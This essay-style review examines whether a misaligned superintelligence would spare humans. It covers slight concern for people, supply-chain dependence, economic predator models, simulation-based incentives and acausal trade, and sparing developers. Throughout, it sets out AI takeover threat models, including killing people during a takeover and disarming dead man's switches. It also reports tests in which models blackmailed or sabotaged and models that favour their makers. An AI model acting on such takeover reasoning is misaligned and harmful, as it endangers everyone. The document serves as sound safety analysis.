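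Soares prefers the word "pseudokindness" for a willingness to devote some resources to giving existing weak agents what they want, because he thinks "kindness" suggests too much. He agrees that an AI that devoted even a trillionth of its resources to this in precisely the right way would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he expects most AIs that cared about people at all to care about them in some other way.

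*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives examples of how such concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might put digital copies of everyone into a simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes dictator permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations rather than predictions.

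Several of these futures are terrible, but people could stay alive in them, even under a permanent dictatorship or an unchanging moral code. The examples are therefore better evidence that slight concern wouldn't give people a good future than that it wouldn't keep them alive. For anyone to survive, the AI doesn't need to care in precisely the right way, but it does have to care about the people who exist now rather than some substitute.

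Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that larger preferences would distort a small one. People who love nature might, if they had the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could similarly want to change it. If it also liked cheerful company, it might remove people's capacity for grief, or build cheerful imitations and let the originals die. Soares told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but that he doesn't count an optimised imitation as survival.

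Christiano thinks this makes ordinary consideration sound much harder than it is. When people try to help a creature and see that it hates the help, they usually try something else. An AI that cared about what people wanted could ask them, and it would quickly learn that they didn't want to die. If it was unsure how to improve their lives, it could leave them alone.

Soares replied that people might approve of each change and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers with enough power might commit themselves forever to a foolish philosophy. He also doubts that humans are pseudokind. He might spend five dollars to give all fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them develop until they understood friendship. If most people share this attitude, humans have the same tendency to edit others that he fears in an AI.

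Conitzer draws a similar distinction by imagining humans who are aligned with ants. Looking after ants well by our standards isn't the same as doing what ants would want in terms of their own concepts. But people could tell an AI what they wanted far more clearly than ants can tell us, so the most basic requests would be hard for it to misunderstand.

Soares said the exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with unintended goals would keep people and warp them in some direction it liked, instead of killing them. Part of his remaining disagreement with Greenblatt is about what counts as death. Redwood Research's definition includes severe warping without consent, so the two could agree that a future where this happened to everyone had no human survivors.

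### Whether the concern would last

An AI might begin with some concern for people and later get rid of it. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness with curiosity, which is a rough guide to which information is worth having. Humans are usually fond of being curious, but an AI that wasn't might decide it no longer needed the urge once it could calculate the value of information directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many "seeds" of kindness to disappear in the same way. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they add that developers' early progress might be undone in an afternoon.

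The comparison works only if the AI treats kindness as a means to something else. For instance, an AI might have learned to be considerate because considerate answers earned high scores, and might have no use for the habit once nobody was scoring its answers. But an AI that wanted people to live for their own sake would have a reason to keep that desire, just as Bostrom's sand-counting AI would resist retraining.

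That protection is weak if the desire is weak. An AI that would spend only a trillionth of its resources on a preference has correspondingly little reason to preserve it. The AI might give up the preference if doing so made its design slightly simpler or let it reach a few more galaxies. It might also lose the preference by accident while rewriting itself to serve larger ones.

Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, thinks the concept of kindness could prove confused on reflection. Many people who once took great care to please the gods of the sky stopped because they no longer believed the gods existed, not because they had become less considerate. A superintelligence might likewise decide that "the preferences of existing weak agents" was a confused idea, and see no reason to favour people who are already alive over better people it could create.

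Greenblatt finds this implausible for humans. He doubts that most people, however long they reflected, would choose to kill others who wanted to live. He is probably right about humans, but his argument is weaker for an AI whose concern for people arose by accident in training. Nobody has watched a mind reflect on its values for the equivalent of thousands of years, so both sides are extrapolating from much shorter periods of human thought.

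### Caring slightly and spending slightly

Another objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. One of Greenblatt's critics gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. This shopper would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

The critic supposes that keeping the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion. A galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars, or roughly twelve for each living person, so an AI willing to give up only one star per person would still let everyone die. The critic concludes that slight concern saves people only if the AI has some extra feature, such as a taste for variety, or benefits less from each additional galaxy.

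Greenblatt replies that he isn't assuming either feature. He defines slight concern as a willingness to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, however large those resources are. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, and that some AIs might value human survival but value a galaxy more. He wouldn't say that such AIs care enough. He considers a willingness to give up that small fraction fairly natural, since even people who usually judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy.

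This answers the charge of faulty logic, but it makes it less reassuring that an AI would give up little by sparing humans. An AI's enormous resources help people only if its concern for them grows with those resources. If it places a fixed value on them, then the larger the universe, the more it would lose by the delay and the less likely they are to survive.

A toy utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the AI wants it, shows how these objections fit together. Suppose that the AI can reach a trillion units of resources and that its score is

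U = R + (a − d)S + bM.

R is the amount the AI has left for its other goals. S is 1 if today's people survive as they are, and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if there are beings that fit the AI's own idea of humanity, and 0 otherwise. The AI values today's people at a and the imitations at b, and d measures how much the unedited existence of today's people conflicts with its other preferences. Keeping people in shelters takes 10 units, or a delay of about 19 days, and making imitations takes 1.

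| a | d | b | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | Spares people, for a net gain of 40 |
| 50 | 60 | 20 | Replaces people with imitations, for a net gain of 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Ignores people, because sparing them would lose it 5 |

All three AIs care about people, and the first two care equally. If a better shelter design needed only 2 units instead of 10, the third AI would spare people too, but the second still wouldn't. Christiano's point that sparing people would take few resources therefore works well for an AI that hardly cares about them, but poorly for one whose other preferences count against people as they are.

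Under this function, whether people survive also depends on how the AI's concern for them grows with its wealth. Suppose the AI discovers that it can reach a thousand times as many resources as it thought, so the same delay would lose it 10,000 units. If the first AI is willing to give up a fixed share of its resources for people, a rises to 50,000 and they live, but if a stays at 50, the AI lets them die.

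### When slight concern fails

An impatient AI might care in the right way and still be unwilling to accept the delay. Redwood Research's notes treat this as a serious exception. If an AI's interest in the future falls by 5% a year, it loses about 0.4% of everything it values by waiting a month. That is about four million times one billionth, so a very small concern for people wouldn't be enough. Even if its interest fell by only 0.0012% a year, it would lose one part in a million by waiting a month.

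Impatience would also make some AIs less dangerous. An AI that heavily discounted the future would find a takeover that needed ten years of preparation much less appealing, and would be more likely to accept a deal with humans that gave it something now.

A second exception is that the AI might never get round to sparing anyone. Greenblatt says people and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities. Someone might be willing to give a cent to save a rare beetle in another country, but finding out how would take more than a cent's worth of effort. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better. One copy of the AI could take on the job while trillions of others carried on with their work. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

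His critic suspects that long plans make neglect more likely. An AI that could save people with a single decision might sometimes do so even though it preferred something else, but a plan with many steps gives it more chances to switch to what it prefers. Suppose saving people takes twenty steps, and at each one there is a 10% chance that a stronger preference permanently diverts the AI. It then has about a 12% chance of completing the plan.

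In a LessWrong post, Levin objects that such analyses assume a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs carefully. When current AIs defy people, he writes, they have usually adopted a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A much more capable AI might be different. But if a superintelligence behaved at all like this, the fact that it could easily spare people would be weak evidence that it would do so.

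Slight concern for humans would also do little to protect them while an AI is still fighting for control. Suppose killing everyone would raise its chance of a successful takeover by a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth a thousandth of all the resources it hopes to gain, which is a million times more than the AI would give up if it were willing to sacrifice only a billionth of them to spare humans. Greenblatt accepts that only a much stronger concern would greatly reduce such deaths. He adds that mass killing could provoke a more dangerous response, so an AI already gaining power quietly might do better not to kill everyone.

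Levin thinks the fighting would be hard to separate from the industrial expansion, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately and the AI would have to defeat them. It would need what he calls a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping humans alive, strong enough to make it disempower them nonlethally even if that took more resources, but too weak to stop it killing billions as a side effect. This is a good objection to any scenario in which people wait passively for shelter, but it is weaker if the AI is so far ahead that resistance wouldn't hinder it.

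### What experiments on training show

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether values learned in one setting carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. After training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do similar things, it misbehaved in 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

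The researchers also trained the model on conversations less similar to the test, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This dataset was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like examples, but it produced the same improvement in the dilemmas and better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

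These results are evidence against the idea that training can only produce good behaviour in situations it has covered. But the same experiments show that a good score can be misleading, because training on cases like the test made the model do much better on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. The original model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have belonged to a character it had learned to play, and a superintelligence might stop playing that character.

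OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment. Midtraining comes between a model's general training on text and the later training that shapes its behaviour. The researchers gave one model 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, another the same number about AIs making bad choices, and a third neither set. All three then received training in reasoning, but no safety training.

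On questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the two trained on stories about AI usually scored about the same, and in tests where the models acted as agents, none of the three was clearly better. On a benchmark meant to measure sustained concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on stories about good ones. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that training on stories about failures might make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later.

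The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, because the companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that Anthropic's models receive. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical later training adopted different values if they had first been trained on different documents describing how they should behave. Developers may therefore be able to influence which values a model learns, but they can't infer those values from the later training alone.

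The effects of narrow training can also spread in unexpected ways. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in mid-2026, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on harmless-looking facts about someone's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the tastes were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him. The training data would have passed a thorough safety check. The interview also raises the possibility that good behaviour could spread as widely. If so, a modest amount of training in consideration for people might affect much more of an AI's conduct than its developers planned.

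None of these experiments closely resembles the situation in which human survival would be at stake. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most tests to showing an image recogniser a new fork of a familiar design. It says that going from a chatbot to running the world is more like showing it a two-tined wooden fork from below, through a transparent table. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that current language models' apparent niceness is some evidence about those models, but expects future AIs to be different, partly because it considers reinforcement learning more dangerous than learning from human text.

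The tests also measure how often a model behaves well, not how much it values people. A model that behaves well in 99% of tests might care a great deal about people, or it might care nothing for them and have learned what testers reward. A more direct test would give a model many chances to gain slightly more of what it was pursuing by seriously harming someone, when it had no reason to think anyone was watching. If it consistently refused, that would be evidence of the kind of concern Christiano describes, though only for a model that couldn't yet take over the world.

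## Whether trade, dependence or caution would give an AI reason to keep humans alive

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive out of self-interest. It might need their work, profit from what they produce, or suspect someone was watching and would reward it for sparing them. Soares's point about horses suggests that usefulness doesn't protect anyone forever, but an AI might need people for years. Some reasons for restraint also don't depend on people being useful.

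### Who would keep the power on

Yudkowsky has written that losing to a superintelligence could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replies that an AI that did this today would probably doom itself, because data centres need electricity, and people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The chips that AI runs on also last only about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other companies have struggled to copy it.

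A superintelligence might be able to do all this work itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without practising. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the engineers, but they are scattered across the world. An AI that didn't mind dying might kill everyone anyway, though an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to do so for resources.

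A commenter objected that the article exaggerates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously tries to work out how the AI could solve them. For instance, an AI that could run on 1% of the world's chips could switch off the rest and keep them as spares. If chips keep well in storage, it might have decades, rather than six years, to build a chip factory. It would still need robots that could build it. The dependence argument is therefore convincing if the AI would kill everyone as soon as it can, but weaker if it has prepared.

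In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the point at which this protection would end. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Its robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expects chip and AI companies to automate their own supply chains as fast as they can, because it will be profitable. If she is right, a misaligned AI may be able to wait for people to finish building the industry it needs instead of building one in secret.

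The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI will take much longer to become self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra published by the magazine Asterisk, he puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Six years ago he reported on a small delivery robot that seemed about to become widespread. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not a common sight. Humanoid robots have clumsy hands and need frequent repairs. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

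Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AIs on what those workers know, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. It might also invent something better than humanoid robots, such as tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee's delivery robots are good evidence of how slowly a technology spreads when it has to make a profit and satisfy regulators, but weaker evidence about an AI that has taken power and doesn't have to do either.

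People would lose much of this protection well before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Forty million would be 0.5% of humanity. The AI might have to spare some others, because workers whose families had died might refuse to work, but it wouldn't need most of the world's population. Cotra and Lee agree that AIs could direct workers through cameras and earpieces before they could replace them, and Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more earlier. Once the AI needed only a few thousand people, it could coerce them or find volunteers.

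Dependence is therefore a good reason to expect some people to survive early in a takeover. But an AI could rule the world while people still did its repairs, and its dependence on them would give it a reason to stop needing them.

### A predator that plans ahead

A stronger claim, based on an economic model from November 2025, is that a superintelligence able to take whatever it liked might still choose to leave people with a lot. The AI in the model has no scruples and wants to acquire as much as possible. People produce something it wants, such as zinc.

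In the simplest version, the AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either accept the theft or punish the AI. Punishing it hurts them too, so they will do it only if accepting the theft would hurt more. Suppose accepting the theft would leave them worse off by 10 and punishing it would leave them worse off by 4. They would punish the AI, and since the AI can foresee this, it buys the zinc. If punishing it would instead leave them worse off by 15, they would accept the theft, so the AI steals.

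The next version assumes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but that there are equally strong AIs nearby. The game now repeats forever. If the AI takes everything, people move what they can to a rival's territory and never come back. The AI can avoid this by skimming, or taking a moderate amount each time. Its rivals may also compete for people by promising to take less.

In a third version, one AI rules everywhere and people cannot leave. If it expects to rule for a long time, it still does better by taxing people than by taking everything, because people who lose everything have neither the means nor the motive to produce much again. The economist Mancur Olson made the same argument about human warlords, who gain more by settling down and collecting taxes than by looting one village after another.

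Whether the AI holds back depends on how much it values the future. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later period from people it has ruined, and T what it can collect in tax each period. Let δ be the value it puts on something one period from now, as a fraction of the value of having it today. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax if

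δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least 0.78. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190. When δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI steals. The model's author expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, but in the model, such an AI might do more damage if it gained power anyway.

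The last version gives the AI only one chance to take anything. People move first and produce just enough to live on, since the AI would steal any surplus. But the AI can't steal zinc they haven't made, so it may pay them in advance to make more. If a delivery is worth 50 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 40, it will pay as long as it values a later delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one, and otherwise it will leave them alone.

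People do worst in this model when they can't punish the AI, they can't leave for a rival's territory, and the AI is impatient. The AI takes everything only if all three conditions hold. This offers limited reassurance because the model doesn't cover every way people could die. Its AI can trade, tax, steal or leave people alone, but it can't replace them.

Adding that option can reverse the effect of patience, because an AI patient enough to tax people rather than rob them may also be patient enough to get rid of them. Suppose the AI could spend 500 units on clearing people off their land and installing machines, which would bring in 60 per period instead of the 30 it gets in tax. At a δ of 0.9, replacing people is worth 600 − 500 = 100, so the AI does better by taxing them, which is worth 300. At 0.99, replacing them is worth 6,000 − 500 = 5,500, while taxing them is worth only 3,000. With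 these numbers, the AI replaces people if its δ is above about 0.94.

The model relies on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable. Even if the AI is better than people at everything, it can't spend the same hour producing zinc and designing spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the zinc to people. This is correct if the AI's capacity is limited and people use little that it wants. But an AI that can build more computers can add capacity, and the people producing zinc need land and energy that those computers could use. Comparative advantage shows which tasks people should do to maximize total output, but not whether they will earn enough to eat.

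*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a defender of the comparative advantage argument who accepts that AI's owners could outbid people for energy until those people can't afford food, but expects governments to prevent this. That may be reasonable while people still govern the economy, but after a takeover no government could limit the AI's share of energy.

In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "supremacy" for the stage at which an industry would produce more without people than with them. Chess has already reached it, since a human partner adds nothing to the best programs. Once all of chip, power and robot production reached that stage, people's work would be worth less than the food they ate. Cotra thinks AIs could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. An AI that waited until then to seize power would never need people's output, so the economic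 model would give no reason to expect it to spare anyone.

### A settlement with something stronger

A negotiated settlement could also keep people alive, but Mohseni's point about bargaining applies here too. A selfish AI would concede no more than it would lose in a war, meaning the resources it would use to kill people plus anything they destroyed first. Spreading a pathogen or ruining harvests might take far fewer resources than people need to live. Even if people used every nuclear weapon, they might not do enough damage to make a settlement worthwhile for an AI whose machines were too widely spread for anyone to switch it off.

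Suppose a war with humans would cost the AI 2% of the world's output. At today's output of about $100 trillion, the most it would have reason to offer for peace is $2 trillion a year, or $250 per person. That is about 70 cents a day, far below what most poor people live on now. If the economy grew a hundredfold, the offer could rise to $25,000 per person a year, but only if people could destroy a hundred times as much as before, so that war would still cost the AI 2%.

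People also need space. At Bangladesh's population density, all eight billion would fit on about 4% of the world's land. Farming currently uses about a third of the world's land. An AI expanding its industry would want that land most in its first years, before it could build much elsewhere.

It would also be hard to hold the AI to its side of the deal. People might build a dead man's switch, a device that would destroy valuable data centres if they stopped resetting it. This could work while the AI depended on those data centres, but the AI would have strong reason to build others or disarm the switch. The AI might also struggle to persuade people to settle. It could prove its strength by attacking something, which would do harm, or by revealing its plans, which would help people defend themselves.

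An AI that wanted nothing from people could still kill them through pollution, and in principle they could offer it something to pollute less. The more harm they expected, the more they would be willing to offer. But it would have to be something the AI valued and couldn't simply take. Even a bad deal might keep people alive, though that possibility is no reason to build a misaligned AI.

### An AI that suspects a test

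The last reason for restraint would apply even if an AI didn't need human workers or fear human weapons. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that an AI might spare people because it couldn't rule out that it was in a simulation whose operators would reward it for doing so. Versions of the idea go back to at least 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions one called "anthropic capture".

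Suppose some civilisation like ours builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads across much of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that this civilisation should run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. Each would be realistic enough to fool an AI clever enough to take over a planet but not yet much cleverer than that. When a misaligned AI took over inside a simulation, the civilisation would watch how it treated the simulated humans.

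To earn the reward, the AI would have to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code to let them live there for at least a billion years. It would have to do all this before becoming clever enough to find out whether its world was real. The civilisation would then give it ten real planets to use as it liked, as long as it didn't torture anyone. An AI that harmed people or tested its surroundings first would get, at best, a computer to run on.

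A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth faces the same choice without knowing which world it is in. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed and each of these runs two such simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that can't tell them apart should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 2/3. If it values planets equally, the comparison looks like this:

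| | In a simulation (2/3) | In the real world (1/3) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares people | Gains 10 planets | Loses 1 planet | Gains 6.3 planets |
| Kills people | Gains nothing | Loses nothing | Gains nothing |

The AI should spare people even if it thinks it is probably in the real world. Given these gains and losses, sparing them benefits it on average as long as the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven.

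The true sacrifice could be much larger than one planet, because sparing people may delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. To see what the civilisation would have to pay, let n be the number of simulated takeovers for each real one, G the reward in each simulation and c the AI's loss if its world is real. The chance of being in a simulation is n/(n + 1), so sparing people is worthwhile if

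nG > c.

With two simulations for each real takeover and a one-year delay, each reward must be worth more than one and a half galaxies. Two such rewards total about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of what such a civilisation could reach. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeded, it would have to make up for the 999 that failed, which would still take only about one part in five million of its resources.

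An AI that wanted only to survive might accept much less. Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing survival to a simulated AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humans, giving it a 50% chance if it only spares people, and at most 25% if it harms them needlessly. Suppose such an AI is sure to survive if its world is real, and has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. Its chance of survival would be about 67% if it spared people and at most 50% if it harmed them. Handing over power would raise that chance to nearly 100%, provided the successor kept its promise to protect the old AI.

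Matolcsi admits that the plan could fail in several ways. The AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would, and keep Earth for itself. It might want something so cruel that no decent civilisation would reward it with ten planets. It might also decide that simulators with other wishes were just as likely. And the reward, like a slight concern for people, would do little to restrain an AI still fighting for control.

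An AI that followed Matolcsi's reasoning could still spare only a small part of humanity. He would give it ten planets for leaving people alone, with the reward shrinking for each person killed during the takeover, and two planets for permanently leaving some human population alive in freedom. With the numbers in the table, even the two-planet reward gives the AI an expected gain of one planet.

### What Soares says in reply

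Matolcsi was answering Soares, who had argued that no argument from decision theory would make a misaligned AI generous. Soares holds that such an AI cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He also holds that simulators have no particular reason to reward kindness to humans and might just as well reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals. Soares added several objections in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

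One of Soares's objections is that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the real universe instead of its own experiences. Such an AI would choose the policy that led to the most paperclips overall, however many of its copies were in simulations. The formula supports him, because n and G matter only through their product. A million rewards of ten planets are worth as much to this AI as one reward of ten million. Soares is right that the reward, not the number of simulations, would motivate the AI, but this doesn't defeat the proposal as long as someone provides the reward.

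Matolcsi accepts the point for an ideally rational AI, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will reason like one. Many people would be more impressed by the thought that they were probably in a simulation than by an abstract bargain of the same value, and a real AI might be too.

Soares thinks an AI that cared only about its own experiences would treat the offer as a threat, because the simulators would create copies of it and make things worse for those that refused. An agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, so a sensible AI might ignore them all. Matolcsi answers that he would make every simulated AI better off than if he had never created it. That seems accurate for the planets, but less so for the plan to switch off some AIs that want only to survive.

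Soares's most serious objection is that the rescuers may have too few resources, or better uses for them. He assumes an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which chance events split the world into branches, one for each outcome. Even if someone gives humanity a 20% chance of success, humanity may succeed in nearly all branches or almost none, because the 20% may only reflect uncertainty about which is true. If humanity survived in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 38 billion trillion, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for each doomed branch by giving up everything they had.

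Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this greatly overstated how fixed the outcome is. Tiny chance events decide which child a couple conceives. If one safety researcher's career lowers the risk by even one in ten billion, an event that determined whether that researcher was born changes the odds by much more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 chance events could make a large difference over fifty years, but doubted that they could in the last few years before a takeover.

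The reply helps less than it seems. If humans survived in one branch in ten billion, they could easily compensate the AIs in all the other branches for giving up a planet each. But compensating those AIs for a year's delay would take about twice what the survivors owned.

Soares also doubts that people would want to give up planets. He thinks they can do more with one large universe than with two small ones, and they might prefer to keep the planets for their own descendants. Commenters pointed out that nobody alive today can bind people a million years from now. Matolcsi thinks a few people who remembered being afraid would be enough, and he says he intends to give up planets himself. If only half of the successful civilisations ran the simulations, there would be one simulated takeover for each real one, and the AI in the table would still expect to gain 4.5 planets by sparing people.

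Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI, after taking over, could also run simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring people, which would make the human offer less convincing. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, while the rewards take many. An AI that valued all planets equally would find it hard to offer more than people who would give up many planets to save one Earth.

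Matolcsi and Soares agreed to bet money on part of their disagreement and let judges decide it, but Soares conceded a point before they had settled the terms. He had argued that simulators wouldn't know which of the many possible AIs to simulate, and would waste nearly all the resources they offered on AIs that never existed. He later accepted that this needn't prevent the trade, as long as an AI couldn't tell whether it was real. He still thinks a different group of buyers matters more.

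### Acausal trade and alien buyers

Matolcsi regards his proposal as a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, two people in separate rooms might each have the option of giving up £1 to send the other £10. If each could predict the other perfectly and would pay only someone who also paid, both would end up £9 better off. In Matolcsi's version, surviving humans give planets to AIs in the worlds that humans control, and an AI that predicts this spares the humans in the world it controls.

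The trade works only if each side's choice depends on what the other would do. Soares argues that people today can't meet this condition. If they let a misaligned AI out of its box because they thought it had a 50% chance of giving them half the universe, they would have released a treacherous AI on the same guess, so the AI loses nothing by betraying them. To make their choice depend on its intentions, they would need to understand its mind in detail, and people who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead. This objection is convincing against bargaining with an AI before its release, but weaker against a future civilisation whose own superintelligences could examine the AIs it simulated.

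Other species might join the trade. Greenblatt guesses that naturally evolved life controls a large share of the universe's resources and cares a lot about not being exterminated. Many species could therefore form something like an insurance pool, in which those that survived building AI would give other species' AIs resources in exchange for sparing their makers. Soares thinks the premiums would be high because failures are likely to be correlated, and a fire insurer would go bankrupt if nearly every house burned at once. Members might also find it simpler to recreate the dead in simulations than to trade with a distant AI to keep them alive.

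The buyers Soares takes most seriously are aliens within reach of the AI. An AI that expected to meet them might scan human brains before killing everyone and keep the records to sell. Storing the records would take almost no resources, and a kind species might trade a star for them and give the people in them somewhere to live. This scenario requires the AI to expect to find buyers, but it doesn't require simulations or trade between universes.

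However, Soares points out that there is no reason to assume the buyers would be kind. Some might want human minds for their own purposes, and he expects the results to be strange more often than pleasant. The sale would also come very late. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, so they and the AI wouldn't meet for about 50 million years even if they travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light. Until then the AI would have only the records, and under Redwood Research's definition, people it had scanned and killed without their consent would count as dead.

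## Whether an AI would spare only its developers

A misaligned AI might kill nearly everyone but spare the small group that built it. If that group were a company with 5,000 staff, about one person in 1.6 million would survive. An AI that spared people because of trade, dependence or caution would instead spare everyone, or whoever was useful to it.

If a misaligned AI spared only its developers, it would have taken over without causing human extinction, but the developers wouldn't be in charge. Redwood Research doesn't count an AI as misaligned if a human group controls it, so a takeover in which the developers could give the AI orders is a different scenario. Here, the developers would stay alive only as long as the AI let them.

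Yudkowsky and Soares make no exception for an AI's builders. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another part of their book's supplement, they say AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone.

### Why an AI would not single out its builders

An AI that gives human survival no weight has no reason to treat its developers differently. If its machinery blocked the sunlight or heated the planet to 70°C, they would face the same conditions as everyone else. Anyone with a well-stocked bunker, developer or not, might survive a while longer.

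Soares's argument about rivals in *But why would the AI kill us?* implies that an AI would have more reason to kill its developers than most other people. He expects a superintelligence to worry that humanity could build another one, and very few people know how. An AI's developers know how they trained it and may have kept older versions. If the AI wanted to kill only the thousand most dangerous people, it would probably start with them. Even if it could prevent rivals without killing anyone, it would have no reason to treat its developers better than other people.

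If an AI spared only its developers because it cared about people, it would have to care about an oddly specific group. Suppose training left it with a wish to protect "the people who made me". That could mean the company's founders or its whole staff. But most readings would include people the company doesn't employ, such as the contractors who rated the AI's answers, the engineers who designed its chips, or even the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from. The AI would also have to decide whether to include people like Jacob Coxon, who helped build such systems and then resigned.

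Redwood Research thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the humans alive today. By that reasoning, it would be even less likely to settle on a preference about one company's staff. But people often favor very small groups, such as their own parents, and an AI trained on human writing might come to favor its makers in a similar way.

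A simple model shows what the claim requires. Let k be the resources the AI must spend to keep one person alive, and v the value it places on any person's life. Let g be the extra value it places on a developer's life, and r the danger it sees in leaving a developer alive. Ordinary people survive if v is greater than k, and developers survive if v + g − r is greater than k. Only the developers survive if

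v < k < v + g − r.

The table gives some examples in which k is 1.

| v | g | r | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Nobody |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Everyone |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Everyone except the developers |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Only the developers |

For an AI to spare only its developers, its general concern for people must be too weak on its own to save anyone, while its special concern for developers must be strong enough to outweigh the resources needed to keep them alive and the danger they pose. It would be no stranger for an AI to spare everyone except its developers.

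### Whether models favour their makers

The best evidence that an AI might have special concern for its developers comes from tests of whether current models go easy on the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked for each model's thoughts in 25 different ways and scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to play down their own company's controversies compared with those of other companies, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not.

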